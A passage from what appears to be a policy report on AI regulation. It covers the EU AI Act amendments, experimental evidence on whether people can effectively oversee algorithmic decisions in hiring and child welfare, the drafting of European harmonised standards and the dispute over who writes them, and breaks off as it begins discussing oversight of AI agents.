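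The amendment is more helpful on bias. It moves the permission to process sensitive data into a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. Parliament and Council reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that tools outside the high-risk tier can keep people from public services. An employer may now use data on its own applicants' ethnic origin to test the ranking tool for bias, if this is strictly necessary and the employer meets the same conditions as a provider. Such tests matter because a model that is fair on the vendor's data can be unfair elsewhere, as Yang and colleagues found for X-rays. However, the extension does not require employers to run them.

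Lawmakers weakened the duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Since February 2025, providers and deployers of any AI system had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. The lawmakers found that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not describe anything already in force as rolled back, but this duty was in force and is now weaker.

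The same guide notes that the amendment added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The lawmakers cited victims' dignity, the right that the 2019 guidelines had exempted from balancing.

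The literacy change matters to the recruiter because Article 26 will not entitle her to proper training and support until December 2027. Until then, her employer can meet the Act's only general training duty with a short online course, even if it doesn't teach her to question a score.

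## What experiments show about human oversight

The frameworks rely on people to catch the mistakes that testing misses, but offer little evidence that people can do so. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared the duties that 41 policy documents assign to overseers with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools in US courts and child welfare.

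Green defined human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. This definition is close to the idea of a human in the loop, and it excludes a manager's decision about whether to buy the system.

### What 41 policies ask of overseers

| What the policy calls for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law | A token human click can take a decision outside the rule |
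| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's facial recognition law | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

One of Green's two claims about these policies is that people cannot do what they require. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system did not flag, and to follow advice that other evidence contradicts. Police officers in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. US judges using risk scores, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

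He also doubted the usual remedies. In some studies, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. He pointed out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

Green also claims that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thought this was circular, because a score has to change some sentences to improve sentencing, and is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

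Oversight can also shift blame onto the person overseeing a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work. The detective could have checked more carefully but had not chosen the system.

The claim about legitimacy does not depend entirely on the claim about ability. Suppose the police force that wants to score residents for burglary found officers who could correct every inaccurate score. Residents could still object to the scoring itself, and the force would find it easier to dismiss their objections by pointing to those officers.

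### Green's institutional alternative

Green proposed replacing reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. The agency must show that the use does not cross a red line, then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. Green suggested testing the algorithm with laypeople in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and tracking overrides once it is in use. None of the policies he reviewed required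 testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes after a public meeting.

Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, which seems right, but it would be slow, and Green limited it to high-stakes uses. It is harder to apply to private employers because they have no elected council to approve their ranking tools, though the experiments would be just as useful to them.

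### Screeners who overrode a faulty tool

Green acknowledged one clear exception to his pessimism, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool predicts a very high risk that a child will end up in foster care, it marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

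In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a tool that gave some families the wrong score because of a technical fault. They calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had noticed the errors. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

| Reports received while the tool was in use | Share the workers sent for investigation |
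|---|---|
| Marked for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Marked for mandatory investigation only because of the fault | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers were good at spotting families whose score was too low. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in that group, compared with 15 percent of the others with a similar displayed score. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, which they noticed mainly at the top of the scale. Even there, they sent 57 percent of the wrongly marked cases for investigation.

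De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several explanations for the workers' success. The workers could consult the phone call and the original county records, which the fault had not changed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed no explanation of its score. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records. Nobody varied these conditions experimentally, so the study cannot show which mattered.

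Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*) studied racial disparities in the same county. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a high score, and reported that the workers had cut the gap between Black and white children from 20 to 9 percentage points. The county then sent the researchers better data, and the table shows the corrected figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*).

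| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main finding still holds, but the first row shows that the gap was about the same with the tool as before it. The workers seem to have stopped the tool from widening the gap, which is valuable, but they hardly reduced it. The figures also do not show what the right gap would be, since one group of children may be at greater risk.

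Correcting the data reversed the comparison of accuracy. With the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also doubted whether the question made sense, because the tool predicts events such as placement in foster care, while workers try to judge whether a family needs an investigation now.

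The order of the steps may have helped. According to Cheng and colleagues, the worker made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then made the final decision. Green lists having people commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's among the few design changes with experimental support. A recruiter who opens a ranked list sees the algorithm's ranking before she can form her own view.

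### When an overseer adds more mistakes than she removes

Even an overseer who catches most mistakes can make the results worse by overturning correct decisions. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. The overseer corrects 60 percent of the wrong decisions but also overturns 5 percent of the right ones. This removes 30 errors and adds about 48, so the total rises from 50 to about 68.

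- She corrects 30 of the 50 wrong decisions, which leaves 20.
- She overturns 5 percent of the 950 right decisions, which adds 47.5 mistakes on average.
- The total after her review is 67.5 mistakes, compared with 50 if she had done nothing.

An overseer who catches most mistakes and leaves 95 percent of the right decisions alone will still make many bad overrides when there are nineteen right decisions for every wrong one.

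To find the break-even point, let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right decisions that she overturns. The share of wrong decisions after her review is

e(1−c) + (1−e)f

This is smaller than e only if ec > (1−e)f, which means

c/f > (1−e)/e

In the illustration, c/f is 60/5, or 12, which is less than (1−e)/e, which is 950/50, or 19, so she adds more mistakes than she corrects. She would break even if she overturned about 3.2 percent of the right decisions instead of 5, or caught 95 percent of the wrong ones instead of 60. With her present skill, she would reduce mistakes if the system she oversaw were wrong more than one time in 13, or about 7.7 percent of the time.

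More accurate systems therefore need better overseers. With a system that was wrong in only 1 percent of cases, an overseer who caught 60 percent of its mistakes would still add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than about 0.6 percent of its right decisions.

Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally harmful. In the illustration she removes 30 mistakes and adds 47.5, so her review is worthwhile if a mistake she removes does at least 1.6 times as much harm as one she adds. This might be true if the mistakes she removes are mostly wrongful arrests and the ones she adds are mostly shoplifters let go.

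The formula can also help decide which cases an overseer should review. In the earlier hiring example, the tool made 85 mistakes, getting 5 percent of the 900 familiar CVs and 40 percent of the 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. Suppose the recruiter is as skilled as the overseer above.

| What the recruiter reviews | Mistakes on familiar CVs | Mistakes on unfamiliar CVs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 40 | 85 |
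| All CVs | About 61 | 19 | About 80 |
| Only unfamiliar CVs | 45 | 19 | 64 |

Reviewing every CV barely helps, and it takes ten times as much work as reviewing only the 100 on which the tool is weak. This comparison assumes that the recruiter judges unfamiliar CVs as well as familiar ones, which an employer would have to test. Reviewing only those 100 also brings back the objection that migrants and carers would go through a different process from everyone else.

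### The 2024 meta-analysis

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an overseer would.

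They expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average performances in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

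People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance depended heavily on which of them was better to begin with. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

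Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, so they catch more of its mistakes and overturn fewer of its right answers. This makes oversight hardest to justify on accuracy alone when the AI outperforms an organisation's staff, which is also when organisations most want to use it. Organisations may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as giving applicants someone who will listen to them.

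The experiments varied widely, and many participants were students or online workers with little at stake, so the averages cannot predict how well an experienced recruiter would do. Across the experiments, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, which is consistent with Green's doubts about both transparency and "meaningful" oversight.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

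The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment on human oversight and discrimination in AI-assisted decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first measured the effort and trustworthiness of about 500 people in laboratory tasks, then used the data to train two AI advisers. They designed one only for accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. They programmed the other to be fair on gender and nationality. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, with or without an AI recommendation.

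The professionals overseeing the AI were as likely to follow the discriminatory adviser as the fair one. The discriminatory adviser shifted their choices against women and Italians, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair adviser reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that the overseers in this experiment largely ignored the AI's advice. Both accounts can be true, because recommendations that people follow only occasionally can still shift the overall result.

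This is worrying because, under the break-even condition, overseers who overturn right and wrong recommendations equally often (so that c equals f) reduce mistakes only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The experiment does not give values for c and f, because it compared two advisers rather than right and wrong recommendations. But it found no sign that professionals were selective in the way oversight requires.

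Their task also differed from the one in Allegheny County. A screener who sees a low score beside a long history of abuse has evidence that the score is wrong. A hiring manager who sees a recommendation for one man over one woman may have no such evidence, because the man could be the better candidate. The discrimination becomes visible only across many decisions, which no single decision-maker sees.

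In interviews, participants said they generally put their employer's interests before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommended giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the combined results of people and AI.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Few researchers have been able to test oversight on real decisions with a control group. Grimon and Mills (2025) did so in *Better Together?*, which studied child protection teams in a US county with a sample of 4,681. The teams had access to a risk score for a random selection of reported families. They could choose whether to consult it, and workers still decided whether to investigate.

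Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose team had access to the score, although the overall rate of investigations did not change. Teams with the score chose different families to visit, but not simply those with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that having the score let them focus on information it lacked, such as recent changes in the family. They investigated Black children with low scores less often, without a detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample.

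This trial is the best evidence that people and an algorithm can do well together, because it measured children's health rather than agreement with a score. The tool helped the workers, but it is less certain that they did better than the algorithm would have alone, because the law did not permit a trial group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have performed, and found that workers with the tool probably did better on both children's welfare and equity.

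Each team had about five people in the room, time to discuss each case and access to the family's history. An employer that leaves one hurried recruiter to review every CV is unlikely to get the same result.

### Generative AI and the 2026 update

Most of the systems in these studies were fairly simple predictive tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended the evidence to generative AI. They used AI agents to find experiments, read the papers and extract the results, and will repeat the process as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

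The pattern was much the same as in 2024. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This loss looks slightly larger than in 2024, but the studies are too different to treat that as a trend. They all came from peer-reviewed journals and conferences, so many of the models were probably out of date by the time the results appeared. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, the break-even condition will be harder to meet.

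Two findings could help people who design oversight. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, and their gains over people working alone were larger when the AI's output came with explanations. Neither finding shows cause and effect, and the second conflicts with the 2024 results. Vaccaro and colleagues described these analyses as exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each step of the automated process.

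### Conditions for effective oversight

The evidence does not support a general conclusion about whether people can oversee AI. It is more useful to ask what successful overseers had that the others lacked. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies these conditions to the design of overseers' work.

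| Condition | What it means for the recruiter | What the studies suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change or reject the ranking | Necessary but not enough, since US judges had it and often made matters worse |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the tool and the applicant to recognise a mistake | Well supported by the screeners who could consult the original records |
| Self-control | She can decide for herself and keep her attention on the task | Plausible, as time pressure appears to increase over-reliance |
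| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch the tool's mistakes | Plausible, as hiring and lending professionals put their employer's interests first |

The support for epistemic access comes from a comparison between settings that differed in many ways, so it is only suggestive. The meta-analyses also show that an overseer's skill matters relative to the system's. A recruiter can meet all four conditions and still fall below the break-even point if the tool is much better than she is.

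*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns such conditions into a practical framework. The researchers, who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in summer 2025, define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that definition, if all mistakes are equally harmful, the overseer in the illustration is not effective, however many she catches.

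The framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, overseers need the relevant information, must be able to notice it, and must interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available. Oversight can fail if any of these is missing, and more training would help with only some of the failures. For example, a recruiter might overlook a warning about poor scans among twenty others on her screen, or see it and not realise that it affects the score.

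Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In their hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews and makes more mistakes when the sound is poor or the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager watches for transcription errors in individual interviews and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants and can stop the system. A compliance officer assesses whether a reported problem is a fairness issue and can also stop it.

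The layered arrangement fits the Joint Research Centre's results well, because someone who compares hundreds of decisions can see discrimination that a hiring manager cannot. However, none of the experiments above tested it. The researchers tried their documentation template on four cases, including this one, and found that it exposed problems such as two overseers who might each leave a decision to the other. This helps with planning, but it does not show that the layers reduce harm.

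The conditions may also become harder to meet over time. The Allegheny screeners had learned their job without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers hired later would do as well. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. An employer could guard against this by having recruiters assess some CVs before they see the scores. Later checking those assessments against a careful second review could also help it estimate how many of the tool's mistakes its recruiters catch and how many new ones they introduce.

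## Technical standards for the European requirements

The AI Act requires "appropriate" robustness and effective human oversight, but leaves the figures and test methods for both to technical standards. Since 1985, the EU has followed this approach of limiting its product laws to essential requirements and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. The standards for the AI Act are harder to write than most because they have to protect fundamental rights as well as safety.

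### How a harmonised standard is made

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with the law, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. It normally takes five steps:

1. The Commission requests the standard. For the AI Act it turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It sent the request in 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
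2. Experts write a draft. They work in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, and they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone can comment, and the national bodies vote on whether it is good enough to proceed.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
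5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard.

According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the vendor of the CV-ranking tool follows a cited standard on human oversight, an inspector who believes that no recruiter could really oversee the tool has to prove it. Following the standard is voluntary, but a vendor that does not follow it has to show by its own means that the tool complies. The presumption covers only the parts of the Act listed in an annex to each standard.

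CEN and CENELEC shortened this route in October 2025 because the drafts were late. Under the measures in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. If a trade union found a serious gap during the enquiry, vendors might still rely on the flawed text until that version appeared.

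A draft standard can still fail at the enquiry stage. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft on quality management failed its enquiry in January 2026. Too few national bodies supported it, whether counted by number or weighted by population, and it drew 1,288 comments. JTC 21 revised the draft, which has since become the first of the main standards for the Act to be published.

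### Current titles and status

JTC 21 has split its central series, the AI trustworthiness framework, more than once. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, described a single standard when work began in March 2024. By February 2026 there were two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness, and there are now five. The table combines a July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, with later entries in standards catalogues. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

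| Number | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published by July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development |
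| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |

The old titles still cause confusion. DIN lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. The May draft on risk management refers readers to Part 1 for logging, transparency and human oversight, but of these three topics, Part 1 now covers only logging.

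CEN and CENELEC had wanted the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for the logging draft, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, and work on the robustness standard started later. The Commission must review each standard before citing it, so vendors may have little time to use some of them before the postponed rules for hiring tools apply in December 2027.

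Article 15 of the Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, but JTC 21 now has a separate document for each. According to StandICT.eu's summary, the cybersecurity draft covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Keywords hidden in a CV would therefore probably fall under cybersecurity and badly scanned pages under robustness, much as in the US framework. The tool's mistakes on migrants and carers would fall under at least three documents, on robustness, bias and datasets. A vendor that gave each document to a different team could easily miss that the teams were dealing with the same fault.

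*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness requirement means little until someone specifies what should stay stable, under which disturbances and in what setting. The ranking tool's vendor could show that its average error rate stays stable when scans are poor, but the employer may need to know whether the error rate on unfamiliar CVs stays stable when applicants come from another country. The paper found that the planned standards were too general to settle such choices, although the Commission had asked for a range of technical options. The paper proposed adding layers of more specific standards. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it also listed the level of detail among the main problems.

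### Risk management without fixed limits

Risk management connects the other standards. The logging draft takes its definition of harm from the risk management draft, prEN 18228, and the oversight draft has a section on fitting oversight into risk management. That definition includes "interference with fundamental rights" as well as injury, so discrimination against a job applicant counts as harm even if it damages nobody's health.

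The draft prEN 18228 also concerns risks to people, not to the organisation. Under the US framework, an employer can respond to a risk by making the vendor pay for discrimination claims, but such a contract would not address the risks that prEN 18228 covers. The Commission rejected the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's quality management rules partly because it is based on a different understanding of risk.

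The enquiry draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Two vendors could therefore tolerate very different error rates on unfamiliar CVs, as they could under the US framework, but here both might also benefit from the presumption of conformity. An annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

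The Commission could object to this in its final review, because its checklist calls for reproducible tests and clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. But no single error rate would suit hiring, credit scoring and medical devices alike, so fixed limits would probably have to come from more specific standards like those *Lost in Vagueness* proposes.

The logging draft is more concrete. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could be well beyond the Act's six-month minimum, which would help if a pattern of discrimination took a year to become visible.

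The bias draft is narrower than its title suggests. ETUC describes it as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, whether from data or from the design of the algorithm. A vendor that deliberately programmed its tool to mark down career breaks might argue that the standard did not cover it, though discrimination law would still apply. ETUC's description also leaves out the recruiter's own bias when interpreting a score, which the US framework treats as a separate category.

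### What human oversight becomes

The draft on human oversight shows most clearly how a broad requirement becomes engineering tasks. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes its contents list for free as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The list contains only headings, so the hiring examples below are illustrations.

The draft starts from risk scenarios and has three categories of oversight measure. They differ mainly in when a person looks at the system:

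- Retrospective review takes place after the system has produced its output. Someone might check last month's rankings for signs that carers did unusually badly.
- Alert-triggered intervention starts with a signal. The tool might flag a CV it cannot read and wait for the recruiter.
- Continuous monitoring means watching the system while it runs, as an operator in a control room does.

This is more practical than the 2019 guidelines' division into humans in the loop, on the loop and in command, because it raises the question of how quickly someone must act. The draft has a clause on the reaction timeframe. For example, if rejection letters go out two days after the ranking, a recruiter has two days to correct a mistake before it reaches an applicant. Two other clauses cover cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict. A framework that only calls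 for a human in the loop doesn't address any of these problems.

Retrospective review can cover many decisions at once, so it could detect the kind of discrimination that overseers failed to prevent in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. But if the discrimination is found after the job has gone to someone else, the rejected applicant has already lost her chance, so retrospective review works best as a supplement to earlier checks.

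The draft seems to go further than the Act on automation bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, whereas the draft has one clause on awareness and another on testing. A good test for the ranking tool would mix known mistakes into a pile of correct scores, then count how many mistakes recruiters catch and how many correct scores they overturn. Both counts are needed to calculate whether their review removes more mistakes than it adds. A questionnaire asking recruiters whether they had heard of automation bias would cost far less but show almost nothing, so the value of the testing clause depends heavily on what its final wording accepts as a test.

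The draft also has separate functional requirements for four kinds of intervention.

| Function | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Disregard | She assesses a CV without using its score |
| Override | She replaces the tool's ranking with her own |
| Reverse | She withdraws a rejection that followed from the ranking |
| Safe state transition | She stops the ranking, and the tool shows CVs in order of arrival |

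Separating these forms of control is useful because a system can offer one without the others. For example, a recruiter may be free to ignore a score even though the software has already sent the rejection. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, for instance if a machine is holding a heavy load, so a safe state is a better goal than a simple off switch.

For remote biometric identification, the headings include technical measures to block unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent. The Act requires a second reviewer, who would add little without that independence.

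Some oversight will still depend on the employer. The draft covers measures that deployers carry out, limits to the risk that may remain with them, and training material for overseers. But the standard is for providers, and in its checklist the Commission prefers requirements on products to requirements on a company's staff or resources. Even a very good standard may therefore be unable to ensure that the recruiter has more than 29 seconds per CV.

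### Ethics as guidance

JTC 21 produces several kinds of document. A European standard (EN) can contain requirements and is the kind that can become a harmonised standard. A technical specification (TS) has a lower status, and a technical report (TR) mainly provides information.

The July list mostly confirms the suspicion that ethical and societal matters get reports and specifications, which are weaker than European standards. JTC 21 is preparing a report on assessing effects on fundamental rights, a specification on tools for handling ethical issues, and another on training organisations in AI ethics and social concerns. It published a report on environmentally sustainable AI in 2025. European standards are on course to cover human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

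EN 18274:2026 sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, and prEN 18287 will contain requirements for evaluating environmental impact. A European standard on bias is in preparation, and the draft standard on risk management covers fundamental rights through its definition of harm.

The scope of the Commission's request matters more than the type of document. Neither ethics nor environmental impact is among the request's ten areas, so a company that hired an ethicist who met every requirement of EN 18274 would gain no presumption of conformity by doing so. The request follows the Act, which imposes no general duty on societal and environmental well-being. JTC 21 can write good guidance on the subject, but companies lack a strong reason to use it without a legal duty, which JTC 21 cannot create.

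### The dispute over who writes the standards

Before the Act became law, Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that the standards bodies the Act relies on seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to make the decisions needed to protect fundamental rights. One such decision is how many wrongful rejections to tolerate, which is not a technical question.

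Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 percent. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each. Civil society made up 9 percent. The European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them, and could only decide whether to endorse the result.

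The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and working documents, and the names of consultants' clients, and to improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked how the Commission could disclaim responsibility when the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor standardisation in detail.

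In February 2026 the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting of standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. It argued that drafting needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

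The two counts differ less than they first appear to. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures leave 45 percent for everyone outside companies and consultancies, while the Commission's figure is above 50 percent. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that the responses may not be representative. Neither count shows that civil society has much weight on its own, because the Commission's figure combines it with three other groups. Seats also don't fully measure influence. ETUC leads the committee's inclusiveness group and an association of small businesses chairs the working group on risk management, but the environmental organisation mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions.

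Secrecy is harder to defend than industry's presence. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the committee's code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The committee's working documents also stay internal. The Commission replied that rules against conflicts of interest would exclude the companies whose expertise it needs. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. The Commission also said that disclosing drafting documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The two bodies do sell standards, but publishing a list of experts' employers would hardly remove the need to buy them.

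CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said they had done more than is customary to inform the public. The Commission also relied on the enquiry, and argued that a 2024 ruling giving the public access to harmonised standards does not apply to drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether agendas, minutes and lists of participants should be public. The choices that outsiders might have disputed are already in a standard by the time it is cited.

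The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that on 25 November Anjinho found no maladministration. She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press these bodies for more open procedures, and made several suggestions.

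Under the risk management draft, each provider decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the hardest question. Critics had feared that a private committee would settle questions of rights, but a vendor choosing its own threshold for wrongful rejections faces less outside scrutiny than that committee, JTC 21, whose process at least involves trade unions, consumer groups and a public enquiry.

The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, and notes that it includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it may come too late to make the drafting of the first AI standards more open.

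## Guidelines for overseeing AI agents

Most of the frameworks so far were written for systems that produce an output, such as a score, for a person to accept or reject. An AI agent plans its own steps and carries them out, for example by searching the web, changing a database or sending an email. Suppose the employer replaces its ranking tool with a hiring agent. For each of the thousand applicants, the agent reads the CV, looks up former employers, checks certificates, compares the applicant with the others and sends an invitation or a rejection. That makes 5,000 actions. A recruiter with one eight-hour day would have less than six seconds to review each action. If she looked only at the final list, the rejections would already have gone out.

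### Longer tasks and the requirements they strain

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

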